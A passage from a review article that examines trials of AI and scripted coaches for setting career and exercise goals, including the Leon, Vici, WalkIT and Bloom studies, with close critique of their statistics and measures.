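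There is better evidence for having the AI revise the user's own draft, though it comes only from studies of other kinds of writing. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people felt less ownership of an argumentative essay when ChatGPT wrote it than when ChatGPT polished their draft or they wrote alone. *Timing Matters* (2025) found that people who came up with their own ideas before using a language model reported more autonomy and more ownership (4.99 compared with 3.97) than those who used it from the start. Earlier work summarised in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) suggests that the AI should make small changes. Paragraph-long suggestions reduced ownership more than single-sentence ones, and people felt more ownership when they worked the suggestions into the text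 themselves.

Having the AI help refine a goal that the person has already drafted is the most promising of the four proposals because it would help under either explanation of the results. A student who drafts "work on the novel" has already chosen the goal, so the AI only has to ask how many pages she wants to write and by when. She also keeps most of her own words. The proposal still needs to be tested on personal goals, with a follow-up, because the AI could go from suggesting a deadline to rewriting the whole goal, and she could accept the new version without thinking.

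The case for giving extra prompts and examples to people with low self-efficacy is weaker. It relies on a result that may partly reflect the limits of the rating scale, and nobody has shown that the extra help would benefit these people in particular. In the experiment with five chatbots, examples hardly improved anyone's goals. People who doubt themselves might also be discouraged by a chatbot that keeps asking for details they can't supply. Researchers could start by checking whether the effects of existing chatbots vary with users' self-efficacy.

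An assistant could easily measure ownership by asking, "Does this feel like your goal?", and could offer to revise the goal if the user says no. The answer would be a useful warning, but a company that tried to maximise the number of users who say yes would be optimising another proxy objective. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) describes a writing system that increased people's sense of ownership by showing them which text came from the AI. Showing the student which parts of a goal came from her reflection might also increase her sense of ownership, even if the goal were no better for her.

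A low score also doesn't show what is wrong. The student may dislike the wording of the goal about marking, and revising it together could help. Or she may not want to spend the spring improving how she marks. Helping her rephrase the goal until it felt like her own would then make the problem worse, so the assistant should first ask whether she wants to keep the goal at all.

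## An AI career coach that improved progress

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, tested Leon, an AI career coach that asks people about their work and priorities before helping them choose and word their goals. The trial was preregistered but has not yet been peer reviewed. After two weeks, people who had talked to Leon reported more progress than people who had set goals without help, but only slightly more than people who had filled in a written questionnaire on the same topics.

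### A session with Leon

The researchers recruited 517 employed adults, mostly from the UK and the US, and asked them to set three career goals for the coming month. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group typed in their goals straight away. The questionnaire group first wrote about their career, the activities that gave them energy, their priorities and any constraints ahead, then drafted goals and checked whether they really wanted each one or only felt they should pursue it. The app made them spend at least 20 minutes on this. The third group chatted with Leon, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. On average, these conversations took 22 minutes and contained 49 messages.

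A session with Leon has four phases. Suppose a woman who works in a hospital's billing office opens the app. Leon first asks about her background, then about the activities that energise her. She says she loves training new colleagues but spends most of her week chasing unpaid invoices. In the third phase, Leon asks about her priorities. In the fourth, they set goals together, such as "apply for both open training posts by 28 March".

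The woman chooses her own goals, because the researchers instructed Leon to prioritize what users considered most important. She and Leon work out the wording together, with Leon asking about vague phrases and missing deadlines. The paper doesn't report how much of the final text came from the user.

Leon followed users' wishes even when they strayed from the topic of the study. About 40% of the goals in its group had nothing to do with careers, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group and 13% in the control group. Many were about fitness or money. Following users' wishes is a good sign in an assistant, but it meant that the groups worked on different kinds of goals, and it's easier to go to the gym this week than to find a new job. The difference probably doesn't explain the results, since Leon's users who set any non-career goals reported about the same progress (3.42 out of 7) as those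 who set none (3.51).

### Progress after two weeks

The researchers analysed the 323 people who finished both sessions and passed the attention checks. These were the average scores:

| Measure | Leon | Questionnaire | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.02 |
| Felt accountability, first session (1–7) | 3.95 | 3.44 | 3.13 |
| Felt accountability, two weeks later (1–7) | 3.32 | 3.18 | 2.90 |
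| Self-concordance, first session (−8 to 8) | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.76 |
| Goal specificity (0–4) | 2.04 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

(The accountability scores for the first session are approximate, because they follow from other figures in the paper.)

Leon's users reported significantly more progress than the control group (d = 0.33, p = .016). An effect of this size means that the average Leon user reported more progress than about 63% of the control group. Scores were low in every group, partly because people had set one-month goals and rated their progress after two weeks.

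The difference between Leon and the questionnaire was tiny and not significant (d = 0.08, p = .54). But given the margin of error, Leon could be a quarter of a point worse or half a point better, so the trial doesn't show that the two are equally good. The questionnaire's advantage over no support narrowly missed significance (d = 0.24, p = .076), but the questionnaire may still help.

Goals in the Leon group were much more specific, but specificity correlated only weakly with progress (r = .14). Claude also rated how specific the goals were, without knowing which group each goal came from.

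Commitment, self-concordance and enthusiasm did not differ significantly between the groups. In contrast, AI-written goals and the most capable of the five chatbots both seem to have lowered commitment, and a drop as large as either would probably have shown up here. So a long conversation about goals doesn't have to make people less committed to them. Schimpf and colleagues think self-concordance didn't rise because people in every group had chosen their own goals, which left little room for improvement.

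### Missing people and missing goals

More than a third of the people who entered the trial are missing from the analysis. Of the 84 who quit during the first session, 53 were in the questionnaire group, probably because of the 20-minute minimum. The people who stayed in that group may have been unusually patient or conscientious, and such people may also make more progress on their goals. If so, the trial understates Leon's advantage over the questionnaire. After the first session, the groups lost people at similar rates.

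Of the 105 people in the control group, 24 had no written goals on record, compared with seven in the questionnaire group and none in Leon's. It's unclear what these 24 had in mind when they rated their progress two weeks later. If their ratings averaged 2.5, the other 81 would have averaged about 3.17, and the lead of Leon's group over them would be 0.28 points instead of 0.43. The paper doesn't report progress ratings with these people excluded. Getting people to write down a goal is a real benefit, but an app could do that without an AI coach by requiring them to fill in a text box.

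All the progress scores are also self-reported. People rated statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan", and nobody checked whether they had taken steps such as sending a job application. This matters especially for Leon, because people who feel accountable to an app may overstate their progress to it, which could raise reported progress without raising actual progress. On the other hand, Leon's users had more specific goals, which make it harder to call two mediocre weeks a success.

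### How accountability could matter when progress hardly differs

Felt accountability is the sense that one will have to answer for one's actions. The researchers measured it with questions such as whether people expected the system to hold them to their goals. Leon's users scored higher than the questionnaire group (d = 0.43) and the control group (d = 0.68), although their average was just below the middle of the scale.

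People may feel accountable to software because they apply social rules to machines that talk to them. The experiment with five chatbots drew on a similar idea to test whether people would be more committed if a chatbot behaved more like a person. Leon has a name, responds to what people write and invites them to check in later, and any of these could make them feel they have made a promise.

Schimpf and colleagues then used mediation analysis to compare Leon with the questionnaire:

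1. Leon's users felt 0.51 points more accountable.
2. Among people with the same kind of help, each extra point of accountability went with 0.29 points more progress.
3. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.31.

The total difference in progress was only 0.11 points, so the remaining effect was about −0.03. An indirect effect can be larger than the total if something else offsets it. For example, a conversation might make people feel more accountable but also tire them out. The remainder here is too close to zero to suggest such an offset.

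The indirect effect is significant while the total effect is not, because the trial measured the two steps fairly precisely, whereas progress varied too much between people to reliably detect a difference of 0.11 points. Detecting a difference this small directly would take about 2,450 people in each group. The mediation analysis needs far fewer, but only because it assumes that the 0.29 in the second step is a causal effect.

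There are two reasons to doubt this assumption. The first is the comparison with the control group, where Leon's lead in accountability was larger, at about 0.8 points. The indirect effect should therefore have been about 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.23, but the published estimates imply only about 0.04, which wasn't significant. The researchers suggest that Leon's advantage over no support came from a broader mix of features. That could explain why other effects were larger, but not why the effect of accountability almost disappeared. The paper's title combines the two comparisons. Leon improved progress compared with no support, and accountability mediated an effect compared with the questionnaire, but neither comparison showed both.

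The other reason is that people who like an app may rate everything about it generously. Willingness to recommend Leon correlated .50 with accountability and .30 with later progress. If we hold willingness to recommend constant, the correlation between accountability and progress falls from .19 to about .05. This adjustment may go too far, since people might recommend Leon because it makes them feel accountable. But it shows that general enthusiasm could easily explain the link.

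Other research makes accountability a more credible mechanism. Schimpf and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 138 experiments by Benjamin Harkin and others, in which getting people to monitor their progress helped them reach their goals (d = 0.40). The effect was stronger when people also reported their progress publicly. To test accountability in an AI coach, researchers could tell a random half of its users to expect a later check-in and keep the rest of the conversation the same.

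### What the questionnaire had in common with Leon

The questionnaire's improvement over no support was 0.32 points, about three quarters of Leon's 0.43. Both made people think about their work and priorities before setting goals, so this structured reflection may be what helped.

The researchers explored this idea after the fact. They had asked everyone whether the app had guided them through a structured reflection, and average ratings were 4.45 for Leon, 4.13 for the questionnaire and 1.85 for the control group. In a mediation analysis, these ratings accounted for all of Leon's advantage over no support and most of the questionnaire's advantage. But the ratings mostly reflect which group someone was in. Within each group, the people who felt well guided may have been those who took the exercise seriously, and they might have made more progress anyway.

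It is still plausible that reflection produces most of the benefit, and this matters for cost and privacy. If so, an employer could give its staff a sheet of good questions, and they wouldn't have to tell a chatbot how they feel about their jobs. Leon's practical advantage might then be that people are willing to finish the session. Its users spent about as long on their goals as the questionnaire required, although the app didn't make them stay, and fewer of them seem to have given up.

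### Support or pressure

Feeling answerable to an app could be a form of outside pressure. In the cycling experiments, motives such as other people's expectations did not increase persistence, and guilt may have reduced it.

Leon's users showed little sign of feeling pressured. Pressure should have lowered their self-concordance, but they scored no lower than the other groups. Accountability was practically uncorrelated with self-concordance in the first session, though after two weeks, people who felt more accountable had slightly less self-concordant goals (r = −.15). In written feedback, about 7% of Leon's users complained that the process was too pushy or unrealistic, compared with 3% to 4% in the other groups, but the difference was only a few people.

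Whether accountability is welcome probably depends on who is asking and whether the goal is good. The woman in the billing office may be glad that someone will ask about her applications, just as people arrange to run with a friend to get themselves out of bed. If her employer runs the coach and can read her answers, the same question feels more like supervision. And if she realises that she doesn't want to be a trainer, feeling answerable could keep her working towards it anyway. The trial measured progress on whatever goals people had set, so this would have counted as a success.

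The feeling of accountability among Leon's users also fell by 0.63 points in two weeks, and their lead over the questionnaire group shrank from d = 0.43 to 0.09. They still felt somewhat more accountable than the control group (d = 0.29). When asked for feedback, only 13% of Leon's users mentioned accountability as a benefit, fewer than in the questionnaire group.

Regular check-ins might help the feeling last, and people in all three groups asked for them. But users might also learn that nothing happens when they ignore the app, and a friend who is waiting for them is harder to ignore.

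### Earlier trials of a scripted coach

A chatbot called Vici checked in with people for months. It followed a script and didn't use a language model. In *Coaching at Scale*, Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022) tested it on undergraduates at a British business school. Each student wrote down two challenging goals before the researchers randomly assigned them to Vici or a control group. In the first conversation, Vici asked how realistic a goal was and what the student would do to reach it. Later conversations covered progress, obstacles and changes of plan. Students in the Vici group had to use it at least once a month for six months and could continue for another three.

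A companion paper, *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022), compares these results with those of an earlier trial of human coaches. In that trial, each student had six one-hour sessions, one a month, with a professional coach over Skype.

| Group | Students assigned | Students analysed | Goal attainment at the start | Goal attainment at the end |
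|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coach (2017–18) | 105 | 94 | 27.66 | 41.15 |
| Control group for human coaching | 105 | 85 | 25.95 | 37.74 |
| Vici (2019–20) | 134 | 75 | 26.06 | 41.11 |
| Control group for Vici | 134 | 73 | 27.22 | 35.01 |

The final scores with Vici and with human coaches were nearly identical, and the two groups never differed significantly. This is impressive for a scripted chatbot, but the researchers didn't randomly assign students to Vici or a human coach, and the second trial ran into the first months of the Covid pandemic. Only 56% of the students assigned to Vici stayed to the end, compared with 90% of those with a human coach, and students who kept talking to a chatbot for months were probably unusually determined. Terblanche and colleagues found that the more often students used Vici, the more they gained, but students who are making progress also have more reason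 to come back and report it.

The researchers calculated the score by multiplying students' ratings of how successful they had been by their ratings of how difficult the goal was. A student who rates her success at 5 and the difficulty at 4 gets 20 points. If she later raises the difficulty rating to 6, she gets 30 points without having done anything more. A coach could therefore raise the score by making people more aware of the work ahead.

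The numbers also differ between the two papers. *Coaching at Scale* reports that the 75 Vici users went from 28.11 to 43.68, and it lists 94 students in the control group instead of 73. Vici's users finished ahead of the control group in both versions, but their average score fell in the first month, and the two groups were level after three months. A two-week trial like Leon's might have missed Vici's benefit. Vici had no significant effect on well-being, resilience or stress.

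### Human and AI coaches in the same trial

Some of the same researchers later compared human and AI coaches directly. In *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot coaching*, De Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026) randomly assigned 114 managers, nearly all at a global education company, to a human coach, a chatbot or a waiting list. The chatbot combined a script with questions from a language model. Both coached groups had one session a week for four weeks in May 2024.

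Managers with a human coach rated their success on their first goal at 65%, compared with 50% for those on the waiting list (d = 0.63, p = .007). Those with the chatbot rated theirs at 55% (d = 0.20, not significant). The results for the second goal were similar. These results don't support the earlier finding that a chatbot can match human coaches. They also don't contradict Leon's results, because the trial had fewer than 40 people per group and so had only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect as large as Leon's.

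Twelve of the 37 managers assigned to the chatbot didn't take up the coaching, compared with one of the 38 assigned to a human. Four of the twelve asked for a human coach instead. Those who did use the chatbot spent much less time on it than the four hours the researchers had suggested. Part of what a human coach provides may therefore be an appointment with someone who will notice if you don't turn up, which is a stronger form of accountability than anything Leon offered.

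The researchers collected questionnaires from all 114 managers, including those who skipped the coaching, so the main results don't depend on who stuck with it. But they did not preregister the trial, and people on the waiting list may have put off working on their goals until their own coach arrived in June. Terblanche has a commercial interest in the chatbot, which makes its disappointing result more credible.

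De Haan and colleagues also included a rare check on self-reported progress in this trial by asking the line managers of 81 participants to rate the same goals. The managers' ratings correlated only weakly with the participants' own, at 0.18 for the first goal and 0.29 for the second. Line managers don't see everything, but agreement this low is a good reason not to treat people's own ratings as a record of what they did.

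De Vaan, Lobo and Srivastava (2026) have registered a larger trial, *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, which is under way with about 200 employees of a financial services firm. Half have a human coach and half have an AI coach. The trial will collect supervisors' ratings of job performance as well as self-reports, and is due to end in July 2027. It could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between the two kinds of coaching. It has no group without coaching, so if the results are similar, it won't show whether both kinds worked or neither did.

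## Exercise and health assistants that propose goals

The coaching trials relied mostly on people's own reports of their progress. Exercise is easier to study because a pedometer or watch can record what people do. Most people in the trials below had volunteered to become more active, so the software only had to propose how much exercise they should do each day or week.

### How an app calculates a step goal

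Walkadoo, a free online programme described in *Effectiveness of an Activity Tracker- and Internet-Based Adaptive Walking Program for Adults*, sends its users an adaptive goal every morning, meaning one based on their recent activity. Many other programmes give everyone the same target of 10,000 steps a day.

Marc Adams of Arizona State University and his colleagues have tested a simple rule for adaptive goals. The software sorts a person's last nine daily step counts from lowest to highest and picks the 60th percentile, which with nine days is the sixth-lowest count. Adams, Hurley and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*, give the example of someone with these counts:

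1,250, 1,332, 3,136, 5,431, 5,552, **5,890**, 6,402, 7,301, 10,103

The software rounds 5,890 up to the next multiple of 25, so tomorrow's goal is 5,900 steps.

Each new count then replaces the oldest one. Suppose the oldest is 1,250. If the person walks 6,500 steps tomorrow, the sixth-lowest count becomes 6,402 and the goal rises to 6,425. If she is ill and walks only 800 steps, the sixth-lowest count is still 5,890 and the goal stays the same. But if the oldest count were 7,301 instead, walking 800 steps would lower the goal to 5,575.

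Someone whose habits don't change should beat the goal about 40% of the time. The goal is the sixth-lowest of the previous nine days' counts, and if tomorrow's count is ranked with those nine, four of the ten places it is equally likely to take are above the goal. The rule rewards walking the same amount every day as well as walking more. After nine days of exactly 5,900 steps, for example, a person's goal is 5,900, and she can keep meeting it without improving. This is consistent with an earlier trial by Adams's group, in which people with adaptive goals and immediate rewards came to vary less from day to day.

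For people without the software, ASU News' *Study finds adaptability, rewards help increase physical activity* (2022) describes a simpler formula from Adams, which averages the highest and lowest step counts from the last ten days. For the nine counts above, this gives about 5,700, close to the software's goal. But if the best day had been a 25,000-step hike, the simple formula would give 13,125, while the percentile rule would still give 5,900.

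### What a step count leaves out

The doctoral student who has long meant to get fit might decide to swim twice a week. Her pedometer would record nothing because she has to take it off in the water. Lifting weights would also count for nothing toward a step goal, and cycling for very little. An assistant that recommended whatever added the most steps would always suggest a walk over a swim, even if she had a sore knee.

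Step counts are also a poor measure of effort. Three thousand steps could be a brisk half-hour walk or a day of pottering around the house. Adams and colleagues therefore also counted the minutes in which people took at least 100 steps, which they classed as moderate-to-vigorous activity. In their next trial, they set goals in minutes of such activity. *The moderating impact of neighborhood walkability on mHealth interventions* (McEntee, Hurley and colleagues, 2023) reports that the researchers tested each participant on a treadmill to find out what counted as moderate effort for that person. Minutes are a better measure of effort than steps, but they leave out strength and flexibility.

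Steps are still a reasonable proxy for health in people who hardly exercise. Someone who goes from 7,000 to 9,000 steps has probably walked more, and walking is good for them. But Adams and colleagues measured activity, not health, and they note that further studies need to check whether such gains lead to changes in disease.

### Trials of adaptive and fixed goals

*An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults* (Adams, Sallis and colleagues, 2013) reports the first trial, which randomly assigned only 20 inactive adults to adaptive goals or a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day for six months. Average daily steps rose by 2,728 in the adaptive group and 1,598 in the fixed group, a difference of 1,130 (d = 0.74). But the adaptive group also earned a dollar each time they met a goal, while the fixed group received monthly gift cards for uploading their data. The adaptive group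 also got a new goal every day, while the fixed group got a monthly reminder. Any of these differences could have produced the extra steps.

The 2017 trial tested the goals separately from the payments. The researchers randomly assigned 96 overweight, insufficiently active adults to adaptive or fixed goals and, independently, to immediate or delayed rewards. Immediate rewards were again a dollar for each goal met. Delayed rewards came monthly for taking part and added up to about the same amount. Everyone reported their steps by text message for 110 days. According to the protocol, *The Walking Interventions Through Texting (WalkIT) Trial*, the researchers told all participants that the ultimate target was 10,000 steps on at least five days a week, so the adaptive goals were intermediate goals towards the same target.

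| Steps per day | Fixed goal | Adaptive goals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 7,206 | 7,546 |
| With the goals | 9,836 | 9,695 |
| Change with each further day | −18.3 | −7.7 |
| Day 110 (calculated) | about 7,820 | about 8,850 |

Adams and colleagues describe the second row as the average for the intervention, which would mean that people with fixed goals gained more overall (2,630 steps compared with 2,149, p = .095). However, their other estimates are consistent with this row only if it shows the start of the intervention. Subtracting 110 days of decline from it puts the adaptive group about 1,025 steps ahead at the end, close to the 1,030-step lead the paper reports for the last day.

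On this reading, both groups walked about 1,600 to 1,700 more steps a day than before, averaged over the four months. But by day 110, people with fixed goals had kept only about 600 of those extra steps, while people with adaptive goals had kept about 1,300. The adaptive-goal group's lead in steps on the last day was statistically significant (p = .028), though about a third of that lead existed before the trial began. Its lead in minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity was not quite significant (p = .086).

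This is roughly what goal-setting theory would predict. A target of 10,000 steps is hard for someone who walks 7,200, so it probably motivated people at first, but many may have stopped trying after a few weeks of falling short. An adaptive goal produces a smaller increase because it never exceeds what the person has recently managed. But it also drops after a bad two weeks, so the person isn't reminded of how far behind they are.

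Immediate financial rewards also produced an initial gain 746 steps larger than delayed ones did (p = .009). Most of this difference came from people with fixed goals, who gained 3,333 steps with immediate rewards and 1,928 with delayed ones. Among people with adaptive goals, the gains were similar (2,192 steps with immediate rewards and 2,105 with delayed ones).

### A year of adaptive goals

A larger trial, WalkIT Arizona, used the same four combinations with 512 adults for a year. The fixed goal was 30 minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity on at least five days a week. *Adaptive Goals and Reinforcement Timing to Increase Physical Activity in Adults* (2022) reports that the odds of being active at all on a given day rose by a factor of 2.34 with adaptive goals and 1.66 with fixed ones.

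Suppose someone was active on 30% of days before the trial. Adaptive goals would multiply her odds of being active by 2.34, bringing her to 50% of days, while fixed goals would multiply them by 1.66, bringing her to 42%. Adaptive goals would therefore give her about one more active day in every twelve than fixed goals, although ASU News reports that they helped people start daily activity "50% more". The extra day is still useful for someone who rarely exercises.

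Reward timing had the clearer effect on how long people exercised. On active days, people with immediate rewards increased their activity by 16.5 minutes, compared with 9.9 minutes for those with delayed rewards.

McEntee and colleagues found that adaptive goals had the greatest advantage in neighbourhoods that were hard to walk in. Someone in a suburb without pavements may find 30 minutes a day unrealistic but manage 14, which the percentile rule would allow as a goal. Immediate rewards, in contrast, worked relatively better in walkable neighbourhoods.

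All of these results come from periods when people were still receiving goals and payments, so they can't show whether people keep exercising once the texts and payments stop. *Effects of Goal Type and Reinforcement Type on Self-Reported Domain-Specific Walking* says the researchers followed the WalkIT Arizona participants for another 12 months, but that analysis and the two above cover only the first year. Adams was involved in all three trials, so a comparison by an independent team would also be valuable.

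We also know little about how the goals affected motivation. In 2017, participants filled in psychosocial questionnaires, but the published results cover only activity and payments. Some people may have come to enjoy walking, while others may have walked for the payments. Adams and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that payments undermine intrinsic motivation for health behaviours, with the explanation that people have little of it to begin with. Even if payments do no harm, a programme that raises activity without making it more enjoyable may have only a temporary effect, since enjoyment predicted whether people kept their New Year's resolutions.

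### Who should set the target?

People with adaptive goals had no say in their targets, yet they became more active. A meta-analysis cited by Adams and colleagues found that setting goals increased physical activity (d = 0.55), with significant gains whether people set the goals themselves or a practitioner did. In the New Year's experiment, by contrast, people neglected goals written by a language model, perhaps because they hadn't asked for the three aims they received. Someone who joins a walking trial has already decided to walk more, so she may not much mind if software sets her target at 5,900 steps, especially since the target changes daily.

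This explanation needs a direct test, because Adams's trials had no group that set its own goals. Joseph, Pituch and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing 3 Goal-Setting Techniques to Promote Adherence to National Physical Activity Guidelines*, have piloted one. They randomly assigned 24 inactive adults with obesity to one of four conditions for six months:

- a fixed goal of 150 minutes of moderate-to-vigorous activity a week
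- a weekly goal that the participant chose
- a weekly goal 20% above the previous week's activity
- encouragement to be more active, with no stated goal

Everyone also received a Fitbit and planning sessions with a trained adviser. Twenty-one people stayed to the end. With about six people in each group, the pilot could show only that the procedure works. The researchers plan a larger trial that will measure self-efficacy and self-regulation (how well people manage their own efforts) as well as activity, so it could show whether a type of goal changes what people believe about themselves or only what they do.

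They included self-chosen goals because such goals can reflect a person's priorities and free time, which an activity tracker can't detect. The 20% rule can also set too low a goal after one unusual week. Someone who exercises for 100 minutes one week and 10 minutes the next because she has flu would get a goal of 12 minutes for the third week. The percentile rule largely avoids this problem.

### Bloom, a coach that asks first

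A coach can also start from a person's reasons for exercising. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford app with a chatbot called Beebo, which runs on GPT-4o. Beebo follows Active Choices, a counselling programme that human coaches usually deliver by phone. It also uses motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of telling them what to do.

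Suppose the doctoral student tries Bloom. Beebo asks why she wants to be more active, what she has tried before, what got in the way and what she enjoys. She says that sitting all day makes her tired, that she used to like swimming and that evenings never work. Beebo then proposes a plan for the week, perhaps a 20-minute walk at 8 a.m. on three days and a swim on Saturday, and asks what she would change. Once she agrees to the plan, they discuss what might stop her from following it. They review it every week, and she can ask for changes at any time. Beebo doesn't set generic targets such as a daily number of steps.

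In Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset*, Jörke says that a model with simple instructions strayed off topic, gave unsolicited advice and made assumptions about what people wanted. Bloom therefore uses two chains of instructions. The first takes the model through the programme's topics, with a separate check to decide when it can move to the next one. The second makes the model choose a counselling strategy, such as asking an open question, before it writes each reply.

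The researchers tested Bloom for four weeks in May and June 2025 with 54 people who owned an Apple Watch and weren't very active. They randomly assigned 26 to Bloom and 28 to a version without a language model. The control group answered the same reflective questions in writing and saw the same exercise guidelines, but made their own weekly plans from a menu. Both versions sent reminders and showed a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as people completed their plans.

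### Activity and beliefs in the Bloom trial

Across both groups, the watches recorded 1,680 more steps a day during the trial than in the three months before it. The share of people who reached 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31% to 74% with Bloom and from 41% to 71% with the version that had no language model. These gains can't all be credited to the app, because everyone in the trial used it. The weather was probably better than in the months before, and people knew that researchers were watching.

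The language model had no detectable effect on activity. Bloom users gained about 690 fewer steps than the control group, with a margin of error of roughly 850. The gap narrowed by about 230 steps a week, and neither figure was statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge they would have needed hundreds of participants to detect the small effects typical of health apps.

Step counts may also understate Bloom's benefits. Bloom users' plans contained an average of 3.8 different activities a week, compared with 2.5 in the control group, and more often combined aerobic exercise with strength or flexibility training. If Beebo persuaded someone to replace a walk with stretching, her step count would fall even though her plan had become more balanced. The differences in exercise time and energy burned were proportionally smaller than the difference in steps, as we would expect if users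 made such replacements.

The survey results looked better for the language model:

| Change over four weeks (5-point scales) | Bloom | Without the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's activity benefits one's health | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Satisfaction with one's activity | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Enjoyment of exercise | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Self-efficacy for exercise | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Jörke and colleagues chose not to run significance tests on these answers because they had asked many questions without firm predictions. With fewer than 30 people in each group, differences of 0.4 could be due to chance. Stanford University states less cautiously that users' mindsets "had noticeably shifted". The paper's abstract also reports greater enjoyment among Bloom users, but the survey shows almost no difference in enjoyment. The claim rests mainly on interviews, in which some people said they had begun to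 look forward to exercise or had stopped feeling guilty about missed sessions.

The researchers suggest that changes in beliefs may come before lasting changes in behaviour, but four weeks is too short to find out. Believing that one's activity is beneficial could also discourage exercise, since someone who feels that gardening is enough has less reason to go for a run. One participant complained that "the AI kind of was talking me out of doing the work". The same gentleness may help someone who gives up whenever she misses a session.

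Bloom users spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the control group. But when participants explained what had held them accountable, they mostly mentioned the weekly plan, the garden and the reminders, which both groups had. Bloom users valued the chatbot, Beebo, more for adjusting the plan, for example by suggesting that they walk around a shop when it rained. They completed 87% of their planned activity and the control group 83%, so having a chatbot propose the plan doesn't seem to have put people off. Bloom users also rated the choice of plan as more of a shared decision than the control group did, though people can share in a decision without feeling that the plan is their own.

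### A chatbot and an occupational therapist

Yoshida (2026), in *Feasibility and User Experience of an AI-Supported mHealth Intervention*, compared a chatbot with an occupational therapist for discussing broader life goals. Each of 28 adults chose two goals and discussed one with the therapist and the other with the chatbot. The sessions drew on flow theory, the idea that people become most absorbed in an activity when its difficulty matches their skill. Adaptive step goals rely on a similar idea, but a conversation can apply it to goals that no sensor measures.

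People rated the chatbot higher than the therapist on all four questions they answered after each session, but only the difference in the appropriateness of suggestions was statistically significant. A randomly chosen rating of the chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the therapist about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. In their comments, people associated the chatbot with motivation and immediate practical steps, and the therapist with reflection and emotional safety.

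These are ratings of a conversation, including people's guesses about how much it would help. As with the points-per-hour assistant, satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good. The statistical test also treated the two sets of ratings as if they came from different people, which loses the main advantage of having everyone try both. Each participant had one goal of each kind, so Yoshida could have learned much more by asking them a month later which of the two they had worked on.
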